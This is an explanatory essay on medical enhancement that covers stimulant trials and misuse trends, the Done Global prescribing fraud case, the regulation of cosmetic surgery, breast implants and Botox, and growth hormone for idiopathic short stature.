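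Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took 30 milligrams of methylphenidate, 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, 200 milligrams of modafinil and a placebo, one per session in random order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which. The doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Ninety minutes after taking each capsule, the participants attempted eight knapsack problems, twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. The screen displayed the total weight and value of the items they selected.

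Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that rate. But the knapsacks they submitted were worth slightly less on the drugs than on the placebo, despite the extra effort. On methylphenidate they took around 50% longer, according to the University of Cambridge, and spent almost as much time on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones with the placebo. They moved items in and out of the knapsack about six more times per attempt on methylphenidate and seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and could have been due to chance.

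With all three drugs, each move added less value. The decline was about as large as if the problem had been one and a half steps harder on a five-step scale. Bowman and colleagues traced it to the start of each attempt. Although people were more motivated on the drugs, the first full knapsack they assembled had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests that they were choosing more at random.

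The drugs harmed the strongest performers most. People who gained the most value per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on each of the drugs, and those in the top quarter often dropped to the bottom quarter on methylphenidate. Weaker performers tended to rise above the average, but that average was lower on the drugs, and the University of Cambridge reports that they improved only slightly and very occasionally. The drugs therefore narrowed the gap mainly by making the best performers worse. Luck alone would bring some high scorers closer to the average on another day, but it would not normally put them below it.

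The finding still needs repeating with more people. Oddly, people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, even though the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. Participants also took standard tests of memory, planning and reaction time, and their scores did not predict how the drugs would affect them on the knapsack problem. This casts doubt on the wider literature, because a small gain on a laboratory test of memory may be a poor predictor of performance at work.

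*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports a trial that came closer to student life. In it, 75 university students studied four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. One group took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took a placebo both times. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, and the differences were not statistically significant. The title is a little too confident, because with about 25 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Roberts and colleagues found. The trial also didn't test the situation in which a stimulant is most likely to help, since the students had only 35 minutes of reading to do and no need to stay up all night.

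In another recent trial, *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026) asked 151 healthy adults to roll dice in private and report the results, with money for favourable rolls. Those on methylphenidate (Ritalin) lied less than those on a placebo. One experiment is not enough reason to take the drug to become more honest, but it suggests that these drugs can change behaviour in ways users do not expect.

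The best-supported benefit for healthy people is still staying awake, which students noticed in 1936. An earlier review that Roberts and colleagues discuss found that modafinil helped sleep-deprived people more than rested ones. The review also warned that users may overestimate how well they are performing, as soldiers on Benzedrine did. A student who feels sharper on Adderall may therefore sincerely recommend it to friends even if it has not improved the student's work.

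### More prescriptions, less misuse

US stimulant prescriptions rose by 60.1% between 2012 and 2023, and the number of patients rose by 48.2%, according to *The Rise in Stimulant Prescribing*, a presentation by a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) official (Laughery, 2026). Surveys show that misuse fell, even though most people who misuse these drugs get them from friends or relatives with a prescription. "Misuse" here means taking a stimulant without a prescription or in a way the doctor did not direct, so it includes use to get high as well as to study.

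*Misuse of ADHD prescription stimulants in adults* (Maglione, Batra and colleagues, 2025), a review for the US government, provides the main evidence. Its summary, reproduced in CHADD's *Rapid Evidence Product*, cites two surveys. In the federal government's household survey, the share of people aged 18 to 25 who had misused a prescription stimulant in the past year fell from 7.5% in 2016 to 3.1% in 2023. In Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey, misuse of mixed amphetamine salts among people aged 19 to 30 fell from 7.8% in 2022 to 3.7% in 2023. A university press release, *ADHD medication misuse declines among U.S. adults, study finds* (Abrams, 2026), reports a fall from 7.5% in 2016 to 3.7% in 2023, which combines the household survey's 2016 figure with Monitoring the Future's 2023 figure.

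Prescription stimulant misuse showed no sign of a large rebound in 2025. SAMHSA (2026), the agency that runs the household survey, estimates in *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* that 1.3 million people aged 12 or older had misused prescription stimulants in the past month, or fewer than one in 200. It also reports that most of its measures of drug use and mental health among young adults have been falling or stable since 2021. However, Patrick, Miech and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring the Future Longitudinal Panel Study Annual Report* that non-medical use of any prescription drug among people aged 19 to 30 rose from 8.3% in 2024 to 10.5% in 2025. That category also covers opioids, sedatives and sleeping pills, and use of sleeping pills rose significantly, so the increase need not involve stimulants.

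A 2025 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, which drew on a survey of 83,762 adults aged 18 to 64, found that 25.3% of people using prescription stimulants misused them. I.M. Matters' *Study details high prevalence of prescription stimulant use, misuse* (2025) opens by wrongly reporting this as a quarter of all US adults, though it explains the figure correctly further down. Abrams puts misuse among all adults at 1.9% in 2023.

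The same study found that 9.0% of all people using prescription stimulants had a use disorder, meaning the drug was causing them significant distress or impairment, though most cases were mild. Nearly three-quarters of the people with a disorder had used only their own prescribed pills, and 42.5% reported no misuse. The long-term physical effects of misuse are largely unknown, and Maglione and colleagues found no US studies that had followed misusers over time.

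One of the three main explanations for the fall in misuse is a national shortage of ADHD medicines that began in 2022. Abrams reports that, at its peak, an estimated 71.5% of patients had difficulty filling their prescriptions. Patients who are short of pills have fewer to give away, and misuse of mixed amphetamine salts among young adults halved within a year of the shortage starting. The shortage was an unplanned test of limiting supply, and the result is consistent with the sharp drop in amphetamine use after 1971. It was a poor test, though, because the shortage affected the whole country and left no region for comparison. Much of the burden of the reduced supply also fell on patients.

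The shortage cannot explain declines that began before it. The University of Michigan's *Nonmedical use of prescription ADHD drugs among teens has dropped* reports that the share of school students who had ever used these drugs non-medically fell from 10% in 2005 to 6% in 2023. If the shortage alone explained the decline among young adults, misuse should rise again as supplies recover. Laughery reports that 80% of the Schedule II stimulants on the shortage list were at least partly available by May 2026, but Abrams quotes Maglione as saying that misuse had stayed at its lower level since 2023.

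Easier diagnosis could also reduce recorded misuse. A student who once bought Adderall from a roommate and now gets it from a doctor is counted as a medical user instead of a misuser, even if nothing else has changed. This may have happened among adults, whose prescriptions have risen most clearly. The explanation does not fit teenagers, because the share who had ever used a stimulant medically was about 8% in both 2005 and 2023. If many had switched from a friend's pills to their own prescription, that share should have risen.

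Changing habits are a better explanation for teenagers, who have also cut back on non-medical use of opioids and tranquillisers. Among young adults, Patrick and colleagues found drinking at or near record lows in 2025 but daily cannabis use and nicotine vaping at record highs, so this group has not given up drugs in general. Most plausibly, a long, gradual decline was already under way among the young, and the shortage then sped it up among adults. Easier diagnosis probably accounts for some of the change, but the surveys cannot show how much. The growth that Greely and colleagues predicted in 2008 has not appeared in the figures for misuse, so any increase in stimulant use among healthy people is happening through prescriptions.

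### Done Global and the online prescription

Done Global, a California company, sold ADHD treatment online. Customers paid a monthly fee and received prescriptions, mostly for Adderall. The company unlawfully distributed more than 37 million Adderall pills. In November 2025 a jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its former clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances and to commit health care fraud. On July 8, 2026, a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million, according to the DEA's *Health Care Fraud Unit Secures Result in Landmark Case Targeting Executives* (2026).

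Done's business depended on prescribers who did not turn people away. The company spent over $40 million on social media advertisements that persuaded people they had ADHD. It capped first appointments at half the usual length and pressed clinicians to prescribe stimulants even to patients they believed did not have ADHD. It fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not cooperate. Clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds could earn up to $60,000 a month.

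After the first appointment, Done often refilled prescriptions without checking on the patient. Its software generated a message that the patient wanted a refill, and a prescriber signed it. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and refills continued for people in psychiatric hospitals and for some who had died. Brody personally prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people, about 60 each, without examining any of them or reading any of their records. Three mothers testified that the company had ignored their attempts to warn it about prescribing to their children.

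Many insurers require a doctor to justify an expensive or risky prescription before they will pay for it. This could have been a second check on Done's prescribing, but the insurers relied on what Done told them. Done submitted paperwork falsely claiming that its clinicians had followed the standard diagnostic criteria, tested patients' urine for drugs and tried other medicines first. Insurers, including the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid, paid about $12.3 million for the pills.

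Nobody can say how much of Done's business was enhancement, because Done barely examined anyone and its records could not reliably separate healthy customers seeking an advantage from the rest. Some customers had bipolar disorder, depression or psychosis, which stimulants can make worse. An advertisement had convinced others that they were ill, so they thought they were getting treatment. Some presumably did have ADHD.

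Done resembled the diet clinics of the 1960s, but it could reach patients across the country through their phones and automate refills. Its incentives are not unique. Laughery lists warning signs the DEA has seen among online prescribing companies: they charge by subscription rather than by visit, they offer a single service that always leads to one type of controlled drug, and such drugs make up more than 90% of their prescriptions. A subscription company loses a customer each time a clinician decides a patient does not need the drug. Clinicians could prescribe online without that conflict if they were free to refuse and their pay did not depend on whether they prescribed.

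The criminal case was slow. Federal agents stopped He in February 2023 on the way to the airport for a flight to Hong Kong, but the sentences came more than three years later.

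## Cosmetic surgery and botulinum toxin

People choose cosmetic surgery to change how they look, rather than to treat disease or injury. No regulator approves operations as the FDA approves drugs, and the FDA oversees cosmetic surgery only when the surgeon uses a new medical device, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biomedical Enhancements*. A surgeon who has learned to rebuild a shattered nose therefore needs only the patient's consent to reshape a healthy one.

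### From soldiers' faces to elective surgery

Plastic surgery became a specialty during the First World War, when bullets and shell fragments left thousands of men with ruined faces. Harold Gillies, a New Zealand-born surgeon in the British army, opened a ward for them at Aldershot in 1916. The next year the work moved to a new hospital at Sidcup, where Gillies and his colleagues treated about 5,000 men. In his best-known technique, the tube pedicle, he partly cut free a strip of healthy skin, rolled it into a tube with its blood supply intact, and stitched the loose end near the wound. Some weeks later, once the skin was drawing blood from its new site, he cut the other end free. The closed tube helped prevent infection, a serious danger before antibiotics.

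Surgeons performed cosmetic operations before the war. The American surgeon John Orlando Roe described an operation for "pug" noses in 1887, and Jacques Joseph lost his post at a Berlin clinic after pinning back a boy's ears in 1896. The war produced a generation of practised surgeons and public respect for their work. When there were fewer wounded men to treat, Gillies and others took private patients who wanted face-lifts and smaller noses. Gillies is often credited with saying that reconstructive surgery is an attempt to return a patient to normal, while cosmetic surgery is an attempt to surpass the normal.

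Many doctors thought vanity a poor reason to cut into a healthy body. Elizabeth Haiken's history *Venus Envy* (1997) recounts how American surgeons in the 1920s and 1930s answered this objection with the "inferiority complex", an idea from the Viennese psychiatrist Alfred Adler. The surgeons argued that if an ugly nose made its owner miserable, operating on it treated a disorder of the mind. But the unhappiness that made patients want surgery was also the diagnosis, so almost anyone who asked would qualify. Maxwell Maltz, a New York plastic surgeon, wrote in 1960 that some of his patients felt no better about themselves after a successful operation.

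For much of the twentieth century, the American Medical Association's code of ethics kept most doctors from advertising. In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission ruled that this unlawfully restrained competition. An appeals court largely agreed, and the Supreme Court split evenly in 1982, which left the ruling in force. Cosmetic surgeons had more to gain than most doctors because their patients paid for their own procedures, and family doctors had little reason to refer healthy people for surgery. Advertising let surgeons reach these patients directly. It contributed to the growth that followed, as did liposuction, which removes fat by suction and reached the United States at about the same time.

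### One implant, two rules

Timmie Jean Lindsey, the first woman to receive silicone breast implants, had no disease for them to treat. She went to a Houston hospital in 1962 to have a tattoo removed from her breasts, and surgeons there asked whether she would try their new device. Surgeons went on to use silicone implants both to enlarge healthy breasts and to reconstruct breasts, usually after a mastectomy (breast removal, mostly for cancer). About a million women had them by the end of the 1980s, according to a chronology in *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*. The FDA gained authority over implants only in 1976, although RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, says the agency first approved them in 1962.

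When the FDA proposed strict rules for breast implants, the main American society of plastic surgeons objected, arguing in 1982 that small breasts were deformities and that a growing body of medical opinion considered them a disease. The FDA put implants in its highest-risk class in 1988 anyway, and in 1991 it required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness. Meanwhile, reports of connective-tissue disease, in which the immune system attacks joints or skin, had led to lawsuits and alarming news coverage.

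In November 1991, the FDA's outside advisers found the manufacturers' data on silicone implants inadequate. They still voted unanimously that the implants met a public health need for reconstruction and should stay available while the manufacturers collected more data. In January 1992, the FDA asked the manufacturers to stop selling them. That spring, it compromised by allowing women to get silicone implants for reconstruction, or to replace a broken implant, if they enrolled in a study. Only a limited number of women could get them for first-time augmentation, through clinical trials.

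The device and the gap in the evidence were the same for both groups. The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, defended the distinction by arguing that an unknown risk might be acceptable for a woman who had lost a breast to cancer, but not for a healthy one, because the first stood to benefit more. Marcia Angell, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, called this paternalistic and pointed out that adults may take much larger risks, such as smoking. Kessler's reasoning fits the FDA's practice of judging safety separately for each use, but it required officials to decide how much larger breasts were worth to the women who wanted them, which no laboratory test could measure.

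The restriction was enforceable because silicone implants were unapproved. Surgeons could get them only through a study, so they could not use them off-label, as students and diet doctors had done with stimulants. But saline implants stayed on sale, and the number of American women having their breasts enlarged rose several-fold during the 1990s.

FDA approval of breast implants weakened the line between therapy and enhancement. In May 2000 the agency approved two companies' saline implants for reconstruction at any age and augmentation from 18. It rejected silicone implants in January 2004 for lack of long-term data, then reconsidered them the next year with almost the same data, according to *The History of the FDA & Breast Implants*, a campaign group's account. In November 2006 it approved silicone implants from two makers for reconstruction at any age and augmentation from 22. Diana Zuckerman,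 who led a women's health research group, told the trade magazine MD+DI (2006) that the agency's standards for implants had "reached a new low".

The FDA justified the minimum ages by saying that young women's breasts are still developing. That is a reason to wait, but it does not explain why the minimum age is four years higher for silicone than for saline. The limits are also only labelling, so since 2006 a surgeon has been able to give a 20-year-old silicone implants off-label, which the 1992 rule would have prevented outside a trial. The boundary between reconstruction and augmentation still depends on a diagnosis, because someone has to decide whether a small breast is undeveloped. The approval document, reproduced by Innolitics, counts replacing tissue that failed to develop as reconstruction, along with replacing tissue lost to cancer or injury.

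### What the implants did to women's health

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found no convincing evidence that silicone implants caused connective-tissue disease, the disease alleged in the lawsuits. The same study described frequent problems in the breast itself, including rupture and capsular contracture, in which scar tissue tightens around the implant and hardens it. RAPS therefore overstates the study's findings when it summarises them as showing that the devices were safe.

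The FDA reported in 2011 that about one in five women with implants for augmentation had them removed within ten years, compared with about half of those with implants for reconstruction. The 1992 rule therefore gave access to the group with worse results. The rule may still have been right, since reconstruction patients may also have had more to gain.

As a condition of approval, manufacturers had to study the women who received the implants. FDA's *Allergan Natrelle* describes how one company had to enrol more than 40,000 women and follow them for ten years. By 2011 the other manufacturer, Mentor, had three-year data on only about a fifth of the women in its large study. Healthy customers have little reason to keep returning for research, especially if nothing seems wrong.

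In 2011 the FDA also warned of a possible link with anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system that can grow in the scar tissue around an implant. Most cases involved implants with a textured surface. Allergan withdrew its textured implants worldwide in 2019 at the FDA's request. In 2021 the agency required its most prominent type of warning on all breast implants, and a checklist for surgeons to review with each patient. A trial of a few thousand women could easily have missed such a rare cancer, so approving the implants earlier or later in the 1990s would probably not have revealed it.

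### Botulinum toxin, from crossed eyes to frown lines

Botulinum toxin is the bacterial poison that causes botulism, a paralysing illness. It stops nerve endings from releasing acetylcholine, the chemical that makes muscles contract. A tiny dose injected into one muscle weakens it for three or four months. Alan Scott, an eye doctor in San Francisco, wanted to treat crossed eyes without surgery by weakening the muscle that pulled the eye out of line. In December 1989 the FDA approved Scott's product for crossed eyes and for blepharospasm, in which the eyelids clamp shut. Allergan later bought it and renamed it Botox.

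Like Latisse, Allergan's eyelash drug, cosmetic botulinum toxin began with a welcome side effect. In 1987 Jean Carruthers, an eye doctor in Vancouver, had a blepharospasm patient who asked for more injections between the eyebrows because they smoothed away her frown. Carruthers and her husband Alastair, a dermatologist, tried the toxin on their receptionist and in 1992 published results from 18 patients. Other doctors copied them. By 2001, the year before US regulators first approved the toxin for wrinkles, a society of American cosmetic surgeons estimated that doctors were giving more than 1.6 million cosmetic injections of it a year.

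All of that use was off-label, and it was lawful because botulinum toxin is not a controlled substance. But Allergan could not advertise it for wrinkles, so it had a reason to pay for trials even though sales were already growing. In two trials with 537 adults, doctors rated frown lines as mild or absent after 30 days in 80% of those given the toxin and 3% of those given a placebo. The FDA approved Botox Cosmetic for frown lines in April 2002. The market already existed, and many customers had already had the treatment, but approval gave them evidence about it and let Allergan promote it on television.

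Botulinum toxin also moved from enhancement to therapy. Some people who had it for wrinkles reported fewer headaches, which led to trials and, in 2010, to approval for chronic migraine. That year Allergan agreed to pay $600 million to settle a case about off-label promotion for medical uses, including headache and muscle stiffness in children with cerebral palsy. US law had not treated promoting a drug for enhancement as a worse offence than promoting it for unapproved medical uses.

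Cosmetic doses have a good safety record when a trained person injects a genuine product. Treating frown lines takes 20 units, compared with 155 for migraine. In the frown-line trials, about 3% of people had a drooping eyelid, which wears off. In 2009 the FDA required a prominent warning that the toxin can spread and cause trouble with swallowing or breathing, though it knew of no confirmed serious case of such spread from frown-line treatment at the approved dose. The trials did not include counterfeit toxin or unskilled injectors, so their results don't cover those risks.

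### The line survives as a rule about payment

American adults can now buy breast implants or Botox for medical or cosmetic purposes, but the purpose still determines who pays. Insurers generally cover Botox for chronic migraine but not for frown lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasoning is that if enhancement falls outside health care's proper domain, patients have no right to demand it and a fair insurance plan may exclude it.

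Congress drew a line between therapy and enhancement in breast surgery with the Women's Health and Cancer Rights Act of 1998. A health plan that covers mastectomy must also cover reconstruction of the breast, and surgery on the other breast to make the two match. Insurers must therefore pay to alter a healthy breast for the sake of appearance. The Act gives no such right to a woman whose breasts have never matched, even if the operation would be identical, because she has not had a mastectomy. Tax law makes a similar distinction. Since 1991 Americans have been able to deduct the cost of cosmetic surgery as a medical expense only if it corrects a deformity caused by a birth defect, an injury or a disfiguring disease.

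Payers have to set a threshold for covering some operations. Many insurers cover breast reduction only if the surgeon expects to remove more than a certain weight of tissue, which depends on the woman's size, and cover eyelid surgery only if the drooping lid measurably blocks the patient's sight. Such rules are arbitrary near the cut-off, but a clerk can apply them. Judging appearance directly is harder. The Dutch national health insurance once paid for cosmetic surgery if a person's looks fell outside the normal range. The sociologist Kathy Davis watched a medical inspector assess applicants in the late 1980s and could rarely guess which feature they wanted changed.

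This vagueness can do less damage to a payment rule than to a ban. People an insurer turns down can still have the operation if they can afford it, so they have less reason to invent symptoms than a student who needs a diagnosis to get Adderall at all. But access to the operation then depends on money.

### How many people, and what they gain

The International Society of Aesthetic Plastic Surgery (ISAPS) reports over 35 million cosmetic procedures worldwide in 2025 (*New Global Aesthetics Report*, 2026). This is apparently fewer than in 2024, the latest year with detailed figures, for which ISAPS estimated 17.4 million surgical and 20.5 million non-surgical procedures.

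| Procedure | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | 6.21 million | 9.55 million | 7.89 million |
| Eyelid surgery | 1.23 million | 1.87 million | 2.12 million |
| Breast augmentation | 1.62 million | 2.01 million | 1.66 million |
| Breast implant removal | 0.21 million | 0.36 million | 0.34 million |

The long-term trend is upward. The society's *International Study on Aesthetic/Cosmetic Procedures Performed in 2014* estimated 9.6 million operations and 4.8 million botulinum treatments. Short-term changes are less reliable. The total for surgery rose between 2023 and 2024 only because the society's survey began counting more procedures, including scar revision. Among procedures counted in both years, surgery fell by 6.7%. The estimates extrapolate from 2,975 surgeons to about 58,500 worldwide, and nearly twice as many surgeons answered as the year before.

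The survey also covers only plastic surgeons, so it misses much of the trade in injections. In Britain, BAAPS (2026), an association of cosmetic surgeons, recorded 26,840 operations by its members in 2025 but only 5,606 Botox treatments. National trends also differ. British breast augmentations fell by 8% that year, while the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Plastic Surgery Statistics Report 2025* shows US augmentations and implant revisions up by 11%, to 304,234.

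Most people who have cosmetic surgery say afterwards that they are pleased with the result. It is less certain that surgery makes them happier in general. A German study led by Jürgen Margraf followed more than 500 patients for a year and found that they became less anxious and more satisfied with life than people who had considered surgery but not had it. A Norwegian study led by Tilmann von Soest followed about 1,600 girls and young women for 13 years and found that those with symptoms of depression and anxiety were more likely to have cosmetic surgery later, and that the symptoms of those who had surgery then worsened more than other women's did. Neither study assigned surgery at random, so the German patients may have started out more hopeful, and the Norwegian patients may already have been getting worse.

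Both results are consistent with surgery helping most patients but failing a troubled minority. People with body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with flaws that others barely notice, seldom improve after surgery and often ask for more. Several studies have also found a raised suicide rate among women with cosmetic breast implants. A large Canadian study found a similar rate among women who had other kinds of cosmetic surgery, which suggests that the implants are not the cause. These findings weaken the old argument that psychological suffering justifies cosmetic surgery, because the patients who suffer most may benefit least.

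### Beauty norms and the reply from autonomy

Women had about 84% of the botulinum treatments in the 2024 survey, but AFP's *Men getting twice as much plastic surgery, new data shows* (2026) reports that operations on men rose by 95% between 2018 and 2024. Feminist critics ask why so many women want to change healthy bodies. Susan Bordo argued in 1993 that commercial images of beauty push women towards a single ideal, so choices that feel personal can be very similar. In 1998 the philosopher Margaret Olivia Little distinguished norms of appearance that are merely arbitrary from those that grow out of injustice, such as the idea that a nose or eyelid looks better if it looks less Jewish or less Asian. A surgeon who alters bodies to fit an unjust norm profits both from relieving a patient's distress and from strengthening the norm that caused it.

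The critique is stronger because looking young or attractive brings a positional advantage. If most 50-year-olds have smooth foreheads, those who leave theirs untreated look older by comparison. Other people's treatments can then make them suffer, and a surgeon can cite that suffering as a reason to treat them too.

Defenders of cosmetic surgery reply that adults are entitled to decide about their own bodies. Davis interviewed Dutch women about their operations and found that many understood the pressures on them well. They wanted to look ordinary rather than beautiful, and saw surgery as a reasonable way to end long unhappiness. Issues in Science and Technology adds that bioethicists generally do not count a person's strong desires as a reason to override that person's choice. If they did, a patient desperate to survive cancer could not validly consent to harsh chemotherapy.

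This is a good argument against forbidding the operations. It would be hard to tell women that they must go on suffering under an unjust norm until society abandons it. But the argument does not address Little's charge, which concerns what surgeons do. A woman's right to choose a face-lift does not entitle a clinic to advertise by making her ashamed of her face. Restrictions on advertising would address the critique more directly than restrictions on surgery, but the United States largely gave them up after 1979.

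### Who may hold the needle

England now regulates who performs a cosmetic procedure rather than its purpose. Botulinum toxin is a prescription medicine, but the prescriber may let someone else inject it. Dermal fillers, gels that plump the lips or smooth the skin, generally do not need a prescription, and people with no medical training can inject them. Parliament banned both for cosmetic use in under-18s in England from 2021, and in 2022 it gave ministers the power to create a licensing scheme for non-surgical procedures. The scheme still does not exist at the end of 2026.

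The government has begun with the most dangerous procedures. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Cosmetic cowboys crackdown continues with new restrictions* (2026), published on October 21, proposes that only doctors may inject fillers anywhere on the body except the face. This would cover the "liquid Brazilian butt lift", in which practitioners enlarge the buttocks with filler, sometimes in hotel rooms. Save Face, which campaigns for tougher rules, links such unregulated procedures to life-threatening complications and to the death of a woman named Alice Webb. Only doctors, dentists, and nurses, midwives and pharmacists who can prescribe would be allowed to perform deep chemical peels, some laser treatments and injections of a client's own processed blood. Providers would have to register with the health care inspectorate, and under-18s could not have these procedures for cosmetic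 reasons. Offenders would risk an unlimited fine.

The Department of Health and Social Care is consulting on the draft rules until January 13, 2027, and ministers plan to take them to Parliament that spring. Licensing for lower-risk treatments is to follow separately, with no date announced, so the most common injections, such as Botox and lip filler, will be the last to come under the new controls. Some in the industry think the plans do not go far enough, according to Healthcare Today's *Government cracks down on cosmetic surgery* (2026).

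The order is defensible because a botched buttock injection can kill, while the effects of a botched frown-line injection usually wear off. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Restrictions on the performance of high-risk cosmetic and wellbeing procedures in England* (2026), the health minister Karin Smyth writes that the government does not want to keep people from safe cosmetic procedures. Accordingly, the draft rules cover the practitioner's training, the premises and the client's age, all of which an inspector can check, and do not require adult clients to explain why they want to look different.

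## Growth hormone for short children and for ageing adults

American law on growth hormone depends heavily on why someone wants the drug, whereas England's draft rules for cosmetic procedures disregard an adult's reasons. The pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, releases growth hormone throughout life. The hormone makes children grow and affects muscle, fat and bone in adults. Doctors have used it since the late 1950s to treat children whose bodies make too little, but for almost thirty years they had barely enough for those patients.

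### From scarcity to unlimited supply

Only growth hormone from humans or other primates works in people, so laboratories had to extract it from the pituitary glands of corpses, whereas people with diabetes could inject insulin from pigs and cattle. *Human Growth and Growth Hormone* (Graber, Reiter and Rogol, 2021) describes one of the first patients, a 17-year-old who was 129.5 centimetres tall in 1956 and grew to 168.9. From 1963 the US government paid for a national agency to collect the glands and distribute the hormone, but many children still had to interrupt treatment because there was not enough to last the year.

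In 1985 doctors linked growth hormone taken from infected corpses to Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The United States and most of Europe stopped distributing the hormone, and more than 250 recipients worldwide have since developed the disease. Also in 1985, the FDA approved Protropin, a synthetic version. Genentech made it in bacteria carrying the human gene, so supply was now virtually unlimited.

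The FDA first approved the synthetic hormone only for children with a deficiency. It then approved it for children with chronic kidney disease in 1993, Turner syndrome (a genetic disorder that affects girls) in 1996, and Prader-Willi syndrome (a genetic disorder that also causes severe obesity) in 2000. In 2001 it added children who were born small and had not caught up in height. Many of these children make enough growth hormone of their own. The injections make them taller without curing the underlying condition.

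Doctors were already prescribing growth hormone more widely before these approvals. In 1994, according to BioWorld, roughly 7,000 American children had the deficiency for which Protropin was approved, but an estimated 20,000 to 25,000 were taking it, some of whom were simply short. *Controversies in the Definition and Treatment of Idiopathic Short Stature (ISS)* concludes that over 50 years "the availability of GH dictated diagnosis", when diagnosis should have determined treatment.

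### Approval for healthy short children

In July 2003 the FDA approved Humatrope, Eli Lilly's growth hormone, for children with idiopathic short stature, which means shortness with no known cause. To qualify, children must be at least 2.25 standard deviations below the average height for their age and sex, and growing too slowly to be likely to reach a normal adult height. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA OKs Growth Hormone for Short Kids*, this covers boys who would otherwise end up shorter than about 5 feet 3 inches and girls who would end up shorter than 4 feet 11.

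The best evidence came from a small trial. Lilly gave 68 children, aged about 12 on average, injections of the hormone or a placebo three times a week until they had almost stopped growing. CenterWatch reports that researchers obtained final heights for only 33 of them, 22 on the hormone and 11 on the placebo. The hormone added 3.7 centimetres (about an inch and a half).

Genentech's trial found larger gains than Lilly's. Boys ended up 5.2 centimetres taller than doctors had predicted before treatment, and girls 6.0 centimetres taller, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal Assessment Report for Nutropin AQ* (2008). The trial had an untreated group only for its first year, so these gains depend on the accuracy of the predictions. But Lilly's trial may understate what the hormone can do, because its children started about three years older and took a lower dose. A 2002 analysis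 of 38 studies, which Graber and colleagues summarise, put the gain at 4 to 6 centimetres and the cost at about $14,000 per centimetre, or about $70,000 for five centimetres.

Eight of the FDA's ten voting advisers favoured approval, but only three thought the extra height would be clinically meaningful (Murano, 2020, *A Disability Bioethics Reading of the FDA and EMA Evaluations*). The main argument for approval was fairness. The FDA already allowed the hormone for several conditions in which it treated only the shortness. Healthy children could be just as short and gain about as much height, so it seemed unfair to refuse them just because nobody knew why they were short. Murano finds this argument in a briefing document for the advisers' meeting and attributes it to the FDA, though the file's name suggests that the document came from Lilly.

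That argument is hard to rebut for anyone who accepts the earlier approvals, but it has no natural stopping point. A child 2.2 standard deviations below average height is barely taller than one at 2.3 and has almost the same claim to treatment. Which cases count as idiopathic also depends on what geneticists have discovered so far. In 2006 the FDA approved the hormone for children with a fault in the SHOX gene, which explains 2 to 3 percent of cases previously considered idiopathic.

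Opponents questioned whether the added height helped the children. Sidney Wolfe, a doctor with the consumer group Public Citizen, told the advisers that the placebo-controlled trial had found no psychological improvement. In *Testimony Concerning the Use of Growth Hormone for Idiopathic Short Stature*, he also counted 53 reports of raised pressure inside the skull among children taking growth hormone for any reason. After the approval, the FDA's head of endocrinology, David Orloff, insisted, "This is not cosmetic use."

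When the company Ipsen applied to sell Genentech's growth hormone for severe idiopathic short stature, European experts on an advisory group objected to giving healthy children long-term treatment for "cosmetic reasons". In September 2007 the European Medicines Agency's committee voted 14 to 10 against approval. It considered the gain in height modest and the psychological benefit unproven, and worried that years of injections might cause tumours or diabetes later in life. The ten dissenters replied that the gain was well documented and that a large database contained no evidence of new dangers. Ipsen asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application in January 2008, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on the Withdrawal of the Application* (2008).

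The two regulators disagreed mainly about whether extra height is a benefit in itself. The European committee learned during its review that it had not required any benefit beyond height when it approved the hormone for other children without a deficiency. Its position was therefore inconsistent, but healthy children have no disease to justify the unknown long-term risks, which is a good reason to demand more evidence for them. American specialists have since moved towards the European view. In 2016 the Pediatric Endocrine Society recommended against routinely treating every child with the diagnosis.

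### Where the line falls on the curve

Heights among children of the same age and sex roughly follow a bell curve, so the share who qualify depends on the threshold. The table shows how many would qualify under three thresholds in a birth year of 3.6 million children, close to the recent US figure.

| Standard deviations below average | Share of children | Children per US birth year |
|---|---|---|
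| 2.25 | 1.2% | 44,000 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 82,000 |
| 1 | 16% | 571,000 |

Lilly estimated that some 400,000 Americans aged 7 to 15 were eligible, or about 44,000 for each of the nine birth years, which agrees with the first row. MTLR's *Idiopathic Short Stature*, a post on a law review's website, points out that professional associations already use the second threshold to define short stature. Moving the threshold from 2.25 to 2 would change the cut-off by less than 2 centimetres of adult height but nearly double the number of patients. At $70,000 per patient, treating everyone who qualified in one birth year would cost about $3 billion with the present threshold and $40 billion with a threshold of 1.

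Treatment can never eliminate idiopathic short stature if the condition is defined by rank. Eli Lilly tells families that children with the condition are "shorter than 98.8% of other children of the same age and sex". However tall children become, 1.2% of them will fit that description. Suppose the cut-off for adult men is 160 centimetres, and the hormone raises one boy's adult height from 159 to 163 centimetres. He overtakes a boy heading for 161, who did not qualify for treatment. If enough boys overtake the second boy, he will fall into the shortest 1.2% even though his own height has not changed. In practice, doctors use charts based on children measured in the past, so the cut-off moves only when someone updates the charts. If nobody ever updated them, treatment could in principle leave no one below the cut-off.

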